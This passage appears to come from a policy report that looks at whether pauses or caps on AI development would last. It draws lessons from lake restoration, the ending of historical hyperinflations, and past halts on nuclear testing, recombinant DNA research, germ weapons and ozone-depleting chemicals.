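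There may be little sign of trouble beforehand. In Bauer's model, growing reliance on the same underlying AI models slowly raises the size of promise that clients find convincing. The expected multiple stays at 4 until a certain point, then collapses to 1, so a market close to collapse looks the same as one far from it. By analogy, a regulator who watched only whether developers were keeping to a pause would miss the change, and would do better to track how easily someone could break the pause.

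### What happened when managers removed fish from turbid lakes

Ecologists have tried one-off pushes on real systems that seem to have two stable states. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes how a shallow lake can be either clear and full of plants or murky with algae, and how each state maintains itself. In a clear lake, plants hold down the mud and take up nutrients. In a murky one, too little light gets through for plants to grow. Fish stir up the mud as they feed, and they eat the tiny animals that would otherwise limit the algae. Removing a large share of the fish might therefore tip a murky lake into the clear state.

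*Lake restoration*, a 2007 study of more than 70 projects, mostly in shallow Danish and Dutch lakes, suggests that removing fish works at first. In more than half of the projects that altered the fish stock, the water became clearer within a few years and chlorophyll, a measure of algae, fell by more than half. The effects were less obvious after eight to ten years, and lakes often turned murky again unless managers repeated the removal. The most probable causes were that too many nutrients still flowed in, the mud released stored phosphorus, and the lakes lacked stable plant cover.

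Whether the clear state is stable depends on nutrient levels. According to a later review, *Response of Submerged Macrophyte Communities to External and Internal Restoration Measures*, shallow lakes resist a rising nutrient load up to a critical threshold, beyond which the plants collapse. Above that threshold, clear water may not be stable. In that case, removing the fish improves the lake for several years but not permanently, much as a cut only delays growth in the growth model. Managers could not have told from the first few years of results whether the improvement would last. Real lakes are also more complicated than the formula. The same review describes an intermediate "crashing" state in which a few plant species survive the spring and early summer before algae take over.

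If the comparison with AI holds, a pause is like removing the fish, while more chips and better algorithms are like the nutrients. A few quiet years after a pause would then be weak evidence that it had worked.

### What would rule out a software-driven explosion?

Some interventions aim to prevent AI research from accelerating by itself. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance group GovAI, asks when better software alone would set off this acceleration. Like Cunningham and colleagues, he assumes a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In his model, progress helps research by raising AI's capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, and its efficiency, which is how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks.

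An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Capability gains alone spread the same chips over more and more tasks, and the supply of automated researchers does not grow.

He calculates a return for both efficiency and capability, which is the number of times each doubles for every doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if both returns are above one. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate by the growth rate of research staff at leading AI companies. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. Each doubling of effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of two needed for the next doubling. For capability, he combines METR's time horizons with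 data on how long research tasks take people, and gets a return of 3.45.

Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, 49% of the draws produced an explosion, but he warns against reading this share as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. His central estimate puts AI close to the threshold for an explosion, whereas the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which uses a different measure, put it well below.

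In the model, neither return can make up for the other, so a policy limit that held the return on efficiency at or below one would rule out an explosion, however fast capability improved. At the central estimate, the limit would have to lower that return by only about 6%.

A one-off cut in chips would slow progress without changing whether it eventually runs away, because the number of chips does not appear in the condition for an explosion. The limit on efficiency would have to stay in place. If a government dropped it after two years, the return would presumably go back to 1.07.

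The 6% figure also depends heavily on how fast efficiency is growing, and published estimates of that differ by an order of magnitude. In the simulations, the share of draws with an explosion ranges from none in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates to 85% in the fastest fifth. If efficiency were growing tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses for training, the same calculation would give a return of about 2.7, and the limit would have to remove more than 60% of it. The model, however, uses the efficiency of running AI systems, which may grow at a different rate from that of training them. To know whether a limit was tight enough, a regulator would need to measure efficiency growth much better than anyone does now.

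Tadepalli's model also leaves out some of the factors most likely to change the answer. It omits researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which could stop an explosion that the model predicts. In the model, AI never takes over research completely, and if AI becomes better than the best people at judging which research to pursue, this counts only as a gain in efficiency. A limit that looks safe in the model might therefore be unsafe in practice.

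An ordinary compute cap could be more useful than the growth formula implies. If most efficiency gains depend on ever larger training runs, as the evidence on scale suggests, capping the size of those runs would also hold down the return on efficiency. Epoch AI considers such a bottleneck plausible but the evidence for it shaky, and thinks automated researchers might find a way around it.

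## Why did some hyperinflations end at a stroke while other attempts failed?

Several governments have stopped hyperinflations within weeks. Others took similar steps and failed, in some cases only months before they succeeded. The difference usually lay in how the government handled its budget, though foreign backing and luck mattered too.

### How expectations feed a hyperinflation

A government that spends more than it raises in taxes and cannot borrow can print money to cover the gap, which makes prices rise. Once people expect prices to keep rising, they spend their money quickly or change it into dollars. Sargent (1982), in *The Ends of Four Big Inflations*, quotes Keynes's advice that customers in Viennese cafés order their second beer with their first and drink it warm, in case the price went up in the meantime. Each note then changes hands more often, so prices rise faster than the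 supply of notes.

Between January 1922 and August 1923, German banknotes in circulation grew by a factor of 5,748 and wholesale prices by a factor of 25,723. The total stock of notes could therefore buy less than a quarter of what it could at the start. Printing raised less for the government, so it had to print faster to cover the same deficit. Taxes also lost value between assessment and payment, and by November 1923 they covered only 1.3% of German spending.

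Dornbusch and Fischer (1986), in *Stopping Hyperinflations Past and Present*, set out the standard model of this process. People hold less money, measured by what it can buy, the more inflation they expect: M/P = e^(−απ\*). Here M is the money supply, P the price level, π\* the expected rate of inflation, and α how strongly people flee from money. If expectations catch up with actual inflation at speed β while the money supply grows at a constant rate θ, then

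dπ\*/dt = β(θ − π\*)/(1 − αβ).

Expected inflation settles at θ, the rate at which the government prints money, when αβ is below 1. If αβ is above 1, any gap between expected inflation and θ widens, and inflation can keep accelerating even though the government prints no faster than before. As with recursive self-improvement, the outcome depends on how strongly each round of the process affects the next.

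If people foresee policy correctly instead of catching up with it slowly, one deficit can be compatible with two inflation rates. Inflation works as a tax on holding money, and a higher tax makes people hold less. Suppose that α is 5, with inflation measured by the month, and that the government must print 5% of the money people would hold if prices were stable. It can raise that sum with inflation of about 7% a month or about 43%. No steady rate of inflation raises more than 7.4%, so a larger deficit would leave prices accelerating without limit. (The numbers are made up.)

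An announcement might lower a country's inflation from 43% to 7% with no change in the budget, much as guidance from a court might shift the market in Bauer's model of contract law. But this works only if the deficit is small enough for low inflation to be possible. Dornbusch and Fischer judge that the deficits in Argentina and Israel in the early 1980s were too large.

### What four governments did between 1922 and 1924

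Sargent argued that people expected inflation because government policy gave them good reason to, and that inflation could end quickly if the policy changed and people believed the change. This contradicted the common view that inflation had a momentum of its own, and a widely cited estimate that each percentage point taken off American inflation would cost $220 billion in lost output. Sargent's evidence came from four countries that had printed money to pay for the aftermath of the First World War.

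Austria had been printing money to cover between 40% and 67% of its spending. A dollar cost 7,375 crowns in January 1922 and 77,300 in August. The Council of the League of Nations then began seriously considering a rescue. The crown stopped falling on 25 August and retail prices peaked about three weeks later, before anyone had signed an agreement. On 2 October, Austria and its backers signed three protocols that provided a loan of 650 million gold crowns. In return, Austria promised to stop running large deficits, create an independent central bank that could not lend to the government without full security, and accept a League commissioner to monitor its progress. The bank opened on 1 January 1923. By then retail prices were 13% below their peak, and from mid-1923 to the end of 1924 the dollar stayed at 70,760 crowns.

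Hungary followed a similar plan in 1924. On 21 February the Reparation Commission, which collected war reparations from the defeated countries, gave up its claim on Hungary's revenues so that Hungary could pledge them for a new loan. Prices levelled off in March. The law creating an independent central bank followed on 26 April, and the loan of 250 million gold krones came in July. The krone kept falling against the dollar until June and then recovered part of the loss.

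Poland had no League plan and almost no foreign money. In January 1924 parliament gave its finance minister, Władysław Grabski, emergency powers. He tied taxes to the price of gold and set up a central bank that could lend the government no more than 50 million zlotys, the new currency. The old Polish mark lost half its value between December and January, then held at around 9 million to the dollar.

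Germany had the worst inflation of the four. After French troops occupied the industrial Ruhr in January 1923, the government printed money to support striking workers. On 15 October it decreed a new currency, the Rentenmark, worth a trillion paper marks. The decree capped the total issue at 3.2 billion Rentenmarks and lending to the government at 1.2 billion. On 27 October the government ordered its staff cut by 25%. The new notes appeared on 15 November, and from 20 November the authorities held the dollar at 4.2 trillion paper marks. When the government tested the lending limit in December, the managers of the new bank held to it.

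| Country | Period before the end | Growth in prices | Growth in notes | Prices stopped rising | Prices afterwards | Notes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Jan 1921 – Aug 1922 | 110-fold | 39-fold | Sept 1922 | 4% higher after a year | 6-fold by Dec 1924 |
| Hungary | Jan 1922 – Apr 1924 | 263-fold | 85-fold | Mar 1924 | 2% higher after a year | 3.2-fold by Jan 1925 |
| Poland | Jan 1922 – Dec 1923 | 2,402-fold | 523-fold | Jan 1924 | Level until April, then rising again from summer | 3.2-fold by Dec 1924 |
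| Germany | Jan 1922 – Aug 1923 | 25,723-fold | 5,748-fold | Late Nov 1923 | 4% higher after a year | 2.7-fold by Dec 1924 |

(The Hungarian figures for notes include deposits at the central bank. The last German figure, from Dornbusch and Fischer, covers the whole money supply valued in gold.)

Czechoslovakia avoided hyperinflation by acting earlier. In February 1919 its parliament voted in secret to stamp the old empire's banknotes as its own currency. The government closed the borders for nearly two weeks so that nobody could bring in more notes, and it kept some of the notes being stamped as a forced loan. A law of 10 April then limited unbacked notes to about 7 billion crowns, and the government stayed within that limit, mostly by taxing.

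### Why prices stood still while notes multiplied

The continued growth in notes puzzled people at the time, because if printing money causes inflation, a sixfold rise in Austrian notes should have sent prices up again.

Sargent's explanation is that the reforms changed what backed the currency. Before them, the central banks issued notes in exchange for treasury bills, which governments could repay only by printing more notes. Afterwards, they issued new notes mainly in exchange for gold, foreign currency or sound commercial bills of equal value. He compares a government to a firm, whose debts are worth what its future income can cover. A currency holds its value if people expect future taxes to back it, even when this year's budget is in deficit.

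He therefore distinguishes a policy regime from a single action, such as this quarter's tax rate. People who see an action as a temporary exception have little reason to change their plans.

Germany is the best test because it fixed its exchange rate twice in 1923. In February the government used its reserves to support the mark, and wholesale prices fell 17% by March. But it kept printing money for the Ruhr, and the central bank eventually stopped supporting the mark to save its remaining reserves. Prices rose 57% in May alone. The government fixed the exchange rate again in November, this time with a limit on its own borrowing and a budget moving into balance.

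Sargent concedes that the extra notes may have a simpler explanation. People who no longer fear inflation want to hold more money, so the authorities can print that much more without raising prices. In the made-up example above, going from 43% monthly inflation to none would increase the money people want to hold more than eightfold. Sargent prefers his own explanation because the notes increased over many months, not in one jump. Under either explanation, fast growth in the money supply after a reform is poor evidence that the reform has failed. Dornbusch and Fischer think governments often overlook this, and warn that strict limits on money growth after a stabilisation can cause a serious recession.

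### What the critics dispute

The four cases may not be independent evidence. Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* quotes the economist Marshall Steinbaum, who objects that they were "actually one big inflation". The countries were neighbours, had come out of the same war, and faced many of the same creditors. Sargent also selected inflations that had ended, so his cases cannot show how often a change of regime fails.

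It is also unclear whether the budget was the main reason prices stabilised. Austria's prices stopped rising while its ministries were still spending newly printed money, and its budget took two years to balance. In *Stopping Hyperinflation*, Dornbusch adds exchange-rate and interest-rate policy as a third element of stabilisation, beside the budget and the money supply. Austrians followed the exchange rate daily and set prices by it, so holding the crown steady in Zurich also steadied domestic prices. But pegging the currency was not enough alone. Dornbusch and Fischer found that every stabilisation they studied, except Italy's in 1947, had followed at least one failed attempt to peg. Austria had used a British loan to hold the crown steady for a month in March 1922, but inflation then accelerated.

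Poland's success did not last. By the middle of 1924 the government's deficit had returned to its 1922 level. The central bank kept to its lending limit, but the government got round it because the treasury could still mint coins and print small notes. In 1925 the treasury issued over 250 million zlotys' worth of them, which covered most of that year's deficit. The currency peg broke in July 1925. The dollar, which had cost 5.18 zlotys, eventually settled at 8.90 after a coup, a budget surplus and a third attempt at stabilisation.

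The role of luck is harder to measure. Money flowed into Austria partly because Germany and Poland were still in turmoil. In Italy, a new rule on bank reserves coincided with the end of inflation in 1947, but Dornbusch and Fischer doubt that the rule explains much and call the stabilisation "an event waiting for an excuse to happen". The Marshall Plan, a strong government and a falling deficit had already created favourable conditions.

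Scholars also disagree about how much recession and unemployment the stabilisations caused. The number of Austrians on unemployment relief rose from 83,000 in December 1922 to 167,000 in March 1923, then fell to 76,000 by November. Unemployment peaked at a little under 13% in Poland and at 12% or more in Hungary. Sargent reports the Austrian and Polish increases but argues that they were small compared with what the momentum view predicted. In *Hyperinflation after the First World War in Central Europe*, James (2024) considers the resulting recession and unemployment substantial.

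In Germany, 23% of union members were already out of work in November 1923, and the share reached 26.5% in January before falling to 10% by April. Garber (1982), in *Transition from Inflation to Price Stability*, attributes the disruption to the subsidies that heavy industry had received from the proceeds of inflation, and finds little sign that doubts about the reform were to blame. If he is right, even a reform that everyone expects to last can be followed by a painful adjustment, because firms have organised themselves around the old policy.

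Sargent raises what he calls a deep objection, that the crisis may have produced the change of regime. The reform would then be a late stage of the same process rather than an independent act. A government that had announced the same reform a year earlier might not have found the votes or the lenders for it. He thinks this would complicate the language without changing the main practical implications, but it does matter for anyone who hopes to choose when to act.

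### Five plans from 1985 to 1994

By the 1980s, inflation in Latin America and Israel was harder to stop at a stroke because, after years of high inflation, many contracts raised wages automatically to match past price rises. A budget cut today did not cancel the wage rise due next month. Several governments therefore added a freeze on wages and prices, hoping to move everyone to low inflation on the same day. Kiguel and Liviatan (1995), in *Stopping Three Big Inflations*, argue that the hyperinflations in Argentina, Brazil and Peru did not fit much of the classical account of how hyperinflations begin and end.

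The table shows how much consumer prices rose from December to December in the calendar year before each plan and in the first and third calendar years after the year it began.

| Plan | Start | Year before | First year after | Third year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Austral | June 1985 | 688% | 82% | 388% |
| Brazil, Cruzado | February 1986 | 242% | 363% | 1,973% |
| Israel | July 1985 | 445% | 20% | 16% |
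| Bolivia | August 1985 | 2,177% | 66% | 22% |
| Brazil, Real | July 1994 | 2,477% | 22% | 5% |

After one year, Argentina's failure looked much like Bolivia's success. The difference emerged only later, once prices had come under renewed pressure.

Argentina's plan was carefully designed by people who had studied the German reform closely. The government introduced a new currency at a fixed rate to the dollar, froze wages and prices, promised to print no money for the treasury, and issued a table for converting debts whose interest rates had been set in expectation of high inflation. Up to 80% of people approved in opinion polls. The deficit, about 12% of national output in early 1985, was supposed to fall below 3%. However, much of the new revenue came from export taxes and higher prices for public services, which Dornbusch and Fischer regarded as stopgaps, and lasting tax reform did not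 follow. The government loosened the freeze in 1986, deficits and wage claims rose again, and by 1989 Argentina had a full hyperinflation.

Brazil did less about its budget. On 28 February 1986 the government froze prices, replaced the cruzeiro with the cruzado and set most wages 8% above their recent average. With higher wages and fixed prices, people bought so much that shops ran short of goods. The government kept the freeze until the elections in November, raised prices days later, and lost control of inflation within months.

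Israel tried a freeze twice within a year, so the two attempts make an unusually good comparison. Late in 1984, the government agreed with unions and employers to hold wages and prices for three months. It planned to cut the deficit but spent more and more on subsidies to keep prices down, and the deal had collapsed by the following spring. The July 1985 plan included another freeze, but this time the government cut subsidies sharply, reducing the deficit from 17% of national output to about 8%. It also devalued the currency and then held the exchange rate steady, while the United States was preparing $1.5 billion in extra aid. Monthly inflation fell from 28% in July to 3% in September.

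Bolivia's decree of 29 August 1985 freed most prices, raised the price of state-produced petrol steeply, held down public wages and let the currency float. Petrol revenue closed much of the deficit almost at once, and prices stopped rising within about two weeks. When the government let spending rise at the end of the year, prices rose by a third in January. The first decree may have ended the hyperinflation, but the government had to tighten policy again to keep it from coming back.

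Brazil's Real plan dealt with automatic wage rises more gently, after five failed plans in eight years. From March 1994, firms and workers began to set prices and wages in a unit of account worth about a dollar. The central bank raised the unit's value in the old currency every day, so prices in the unit could stay roughly level while prices in the old currency rose rapidly. On 1 July the unit became the new currency, the real. Monthly inflation fell from 47% in June to 7% in July and below 2% in August. An earlier constitutional amendment had freed part of the federal budget from fixed commitments. The conversion took one day, but it depended on months of preparation, and the very high interest rates that defended the currency lasted for years.

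### A commitment that held for a decade

Argentina made a much stronger promise in 1991. A law that took effect on 1 April fixed the exchange rate, soon restated as one peso to one dollar, and required the central bank to back the money it issued with foreign reserves. Only Congress could change the rate. Inflation fell from 1,344% in 1990 to 18% in 1992 and 4% in 1994. The peg survived a banking crisis in 1995, which convinced many people that it was permanent.

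That confidence made breaking the promise more damaging, because households and firms that trusted the peg had borrowed in dollars, and a devaluation would bankrupt many of them. This gave the government a powerful reason to keep the peg, but not the ability to do so. Public debt kept growing, recession began in 1998, and a devaluation in January 1999 made Argentine goods expensive compared with those of Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner. In December 2001 the government restricted bank withdrawals to stop a run and then defaulted on its debt. It abandoned the peg in January 2002. Output fell by 11% that year and prices rose by 41%.

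By 2001 the government's inability to keep its promise was a bigger problem than time inconsistency, the temptation to break it, which is the usual worry about such promises. Sargent and Wallace had shown years before that strict control of money cannot hold down inflation forever if deficits continue.

Brazil also abandoned its managed exchange rate in January 1999, yet inflation that year stayed below 10%. Within months, its central bank replaced the exchange-rate commitment with a published inflation target, and the government tightened its budget. Brazil had been stable for less than five years before the change, compared with a decade in the other country, so ranking the two by length of stability would have wrongly put Brazil second.

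### Why governments wait

If ending a hyperinflation leaves nearly everyone better off, why do governments take so long to do it? The economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen argued in 1991 that groups may all agree a country needs higher taxes or lower spending, but each wants another to bear most of the burden. Each holds out in the hope that its rivals will give in first. None knows how much hardship the others can stand, so waiting can be rational for all of them.

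Suppose stabilising requires 100 in new taxes, and whichever group gives in will pay 70 while the other pays 30. A group then saves 40 if its rival gives in instead. If another month of inflation costs a group 2, it will hold out as long as it sees at least a 5% chance that its rival will give in that month. If inflation gets worse and the monthly cost rises to 8, that chance has to be at least 20%. If the two groups would split the taxes equally, neither gains by waiting, so they stabilise immediately.

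The model therefore predicts long delays where the burden would fall unequally and where people can live with inflation fairly comfortably. Israel fits this prediction. Indexed wages and savings protected many households, and Dornbusch and Fischer report that there was little disagreement about the basic remedy. Successive governments judged the inflation less harmful than the unemployment that a serious attempt would cause. The model also explains why reforms often follow a sharp deterioration, even when nobody has learned anything new about how to stop inflation. It is less helpful for explaining cases like Austria's, where a foreign lender was what was missing.

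### What carries over to AI

None of these economists was writing about AI, so the comparisons here are inferences from their cases. Some of the record seems to carry over:

- A dated act has a better chance when it changes the rule behind later decisions. If developers paused training but went on buying chips and funding capability research as before, the pause would resemble Germany's first peg, in February 1923.
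- An act can take effect before anyone carries it out. The crown steadied more than five weeks before Austria signed the protocols, and markets also moved ahead of events in the United States in 1933 and the euro area in 2012. Developers who race because they expect rivals to race might slow down once governments able to enforce a limit began serious talks.
- A limit on one institution invites others to go round it, as the Polish treasury did with small change. A cap on training runs might similarly push developers towards methods that the cap does not count.
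- Arguments over who pays can delay an agreement that everyone wants. A pause that preserves the current ranking of developers costs the followers most, while one that lets rivals catch up costs the leader.

Other parts do not:

- A central bank can stop printing notes, but no single body issues AI capability.
- Money depends for its value on what people expect, while a trained model works equally well whatever anyone believes.
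- New notes did little harm once sound assets backed them. New chips would remain usable for a forbidden training run under any agreement.
- Printing money eventually raises less and less revenue, which pushes a government towards reform. Faster AI progress has so far brought developers more revenue, so the pressure to stop may not build in the same way.
- Austria and Hungary had an outside lender that could insist on supervision. The United States and China have no equivalent above them.
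- Poland needed three attempts and Brazil six. Each failure was costly but left the country able to try again, whereas a failed attempt to restrain AI might end with someone training the model it was meant to prevent.

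## What happened when dangerous technologies were halted or capped?

Scientists and governments have halted or capped technologies they considered dangerous several times. The three temporary pauses in the table all ended within three years. The treaties lasted longer because each set a standing rule, although states sometimes found ways round the rules or secretly broke them.

| Case | What stopped | Who could defect | How others checked | How long it held | What followed |
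|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Most new battleships | Five naval powers | Declared tonnage, no inspectors | 1922–1936 | Cruiser building, then rearmament |
| Nuclear test moratorium | All test explosions | US, USSR, UK | Remote instruments | Nov 1958 – Sept 1961 | Record numbers of tests |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Tests in air, sea and space | Any signatory | Remote instruments | Since 1963 | Testing moved underground |
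| Recombinant-DNA pause | Two kinds of experiment | Any well-equipped laboratory | Other scientists | July 1974 – Feb 1975 | Funders' rules, later relaxed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Making and storing germ weapons | Any state | No inspectors | Since 1975, with one vast breach | Soviet programme exposed after 1989 |
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Chemical makers and their governments | Reported data, air sampling | Since 1989 | Near-total phase-out |
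| H5N1 pause | Making bird flu more transmissible | A few specialised laboratories | Other scientists, funders | Jan 2012 – Jan 2013 | Work resumed, then further halts |

### Two pauses that biologists imposed on themselves

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, was preparing to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The teacher of a summer course she attended feared that the bacteria could spread cancer, and Mertz dropped the experiment. Other researchers carried on with the technique, known as recombinant DNA because it joins DNA from different sources. By 1974 one team had copied frog genes inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how this result raised both safety fears and commercial hopes.

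On 26 July 1974 Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria types of antibiotic resistance that their species lacked, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Seven months later, scientists at an international conference at Asilomar in California agreed that the work could resume under strict rules.

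Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists universally observed the pause. Both helped organise the conference that reviewed it, and nobody inspected laboratories, so their claim means only that no breach came to light. The pause was also fairly easy to comply with, because most of the field could carry on working and everyone knew the conference would soon take place.

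The pause on recombinant DNA experiments did not stop the race to own the technique. In November 1974, in the middle of the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. The US patent office accepted most of the claims on methods the following March, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the conference's recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. Riskier experiments required safer laboratories and weaker bacteria, such as strains in which only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, no legislature passed a law on the subject. But the NIH funded the vast majority of the research, so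 it could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules.

The guidelines did not cover privately funded companies, and competition made compliance harder even in universities. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently because he misunderstood its status. But Yi reports that the team kept working with the results after discovering the mistake and destroyed them only later.

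Nobody has documented any harm to public health from the technique, and by 1995 most experiments were unregulated. That outcome is good evidence for rules that loosen as knowledge improves, but weaker evidence that a voluntary pause would hold if the danger turned out to be real, because that didn't happen here.

The pause on bird flu research came too late to stop the experiments that prompted it. In 2011, teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. On 20 January 2012, 39 researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days, then extended the pause to a year while governments drew up rules. Both teams published their methods during the pause. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding similar experiments on influenza and two other viruses, then resumed in December 2017 with a new review procedure. The White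 House ordered another suspension in May 2025. Unlike the biologists of 1975, the flu researchers and their critics never agreed on how dangerous the work was, so the debate over whether to allow it recurred.

### Why the nuclear test moratorium collapsed

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, and public fear of the fallout grew. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces how that fear and a unilateral Soviet halt in March 1958 pushed Washington towards a moratorium. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

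President Eisenhower offered to halt nuclear testing for a year the day after they finished, if the others stopped too. All three governments hurried through more tests before negotiations on a permanent ban opened on 31 October. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 116 tests in 1958, more than twice as many as in 1957. It lists none in 1959 and three in 1960, all by France, which had not joined the moratorium.

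The negotiators could not agree on inspections. Instruments sometimes could not tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors. They first asked for about 20 visits a year and later for 8 to 10, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, never went above three. One reason, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, was that the Soviet Union feared inspectors would expose its exaggerated claims about how many weapons it could deliver. American data that later proved wrong also hardened positions by making underground tests look harder to detect than the Geneva scientists had thought.

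The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. It set off 59 explosions in the last four months of the year, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. A series that large would have been hard to improvise, so Soviet engineers had probably prepared for it during the moratorium. The United States began underground tests within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until the spring of 1962. There were 178 tests worldwide in 1962, the highest annual total on record.

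The halt in nuclear testing barely shows in four-year averages. There were 57 tests a year from 1955 to 1958 and 63 a year from 1959 to 1962, even though the second period includes nearly three years without American, Soviet or British tests. The number of tests is only a rough guide to progress in weapons design, and the Berlin crisis would have encouraged testing anyway. Still, a government judging the moratorium in 1960 would have thought it a success.

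The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 lasted because the negotiators dropped a ban on underground tests, which they could not verify. It banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect from a distance. Burr and Montford consider it a public health success because it ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, but also a sign of a deeper failure because underground testing became routine. France and China did not join the treaty and tested in the atmosphere after it was signed. The Arms Control Association counts 2,056 nuclear tests, more than 1,450 of them after 1963.

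A later moratorium on nuclear testing has lasted more than ten times as long as the similar one of 1958. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1991 and the United States in 1992, and neither Russia nor the United States had resumed when the Arms Control Association reviewed its tally in October 2025. This moratorium also rests on national decisions, because a treaty banning all tests, opened for signature in 1996, has never come into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The most likely explanation for its durability is that the weapons laboratories had less to gain from testing. Their designs were mature and they could learn much of what they wanted to know from computer simulations, while better sensors made cheating riskier.

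### Battleships, germ weapons and refrigerants

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy scrapped or cancelled dozens of large warships. They also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years and capped the total tonnage of those they kept. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. It was easier to lie about a ship's weight, as Italy and Japan both did.

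The treaty ended an expensive race almost immediately, but part of the competition moved to other types of ship. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies built cruisers of the maximum size. The United States and Japan used a special clause to turn unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which later proved more important than battleships in the Pacific war. A second treaty in 1930 capped cruisers for the three largest navies and extended the halt on battleships. But by then many Japanese officers resented their country's smaller share, and in December 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. The limits expired two years later.

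Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention was far harder to check. The treaty came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). States promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they created no inspectorate, and equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, then built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Much of it was hidden inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with tens of thousands of staff. One of its aims was to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria, close to what Berg's letter had asked scientists not to make. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the extent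 of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty banned them, and no evidence has emerged that the United States resumed making them. This is probably the best example here of a single act with a lasting effect. But his advisers thought that germ weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones, so the promise was easy to keep. It also failed to persuade Soviet leaders, who by several accounts assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their programme.

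Governments did much better with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required members to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Members met regularly to review the science, and they soon replaced the original cut with a complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Atmospheric measurements exposed later cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

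Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. Governments dealt with HFCs in the Kigali Amendment, adopted in Rwanda in October 2016. The think tank Chatham House points out that a US-led draft was ready years before it had enough political support, and credits the draft with speeding up the final agreement. The first proposals dated from 2009, so having a text ready did not make states willing to act, though it can save months of drafting once they are.

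### Has a pause ever led to a jump afterwards?

In theory, overhang can cancel much of the delay from a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for real cases in several hundred graphs of technological progress, mainly from the group's own 21 case studies and a database of 135 technologies. An example would need a pause with an outside cause, such as a war or a law, followed by rapid progress that came from better inputs.

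The closest match is the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as war diverted industry, and apart from a record in 1947 it barely resumed until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers could get these engines, the record rose very quickly for two years, though it never quite returned to the earlier trend and then stalled again. Few people were trying to break the record, so someone might have used a jet engine sooner if it had mattered more. Optical cables show a much clearer pause and catch-up, but that delay occurred because the next design was difficult and needed three improvements at once.

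AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang seems to be rare. Temporary restrictions tend to become permanent, or end with stricter rules than before. Investors and talented people leave a field that governments have restricted. A pause also reduces demand for the technology's inputs, so suppliers have less reason to improve them. AI Impacts therefore expects AI progress to resume at a similar or slower pace after a ban, if the ban ends at all, but still considers overhang plausible.

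These reasons fit some of the cases above better than others. The rules on recombinant DNA were relaxed over years, which would have spread out any catch-up. The test moratorium ended overnight, and the burst of explosions that followed is arguably a closer match for overhang than the land speed record, though it shows increased activity rather than a measured jump in ability. Demand for chips would continue during a pause that covered only the training of AI models, because companies would still buy them to serve their customers.

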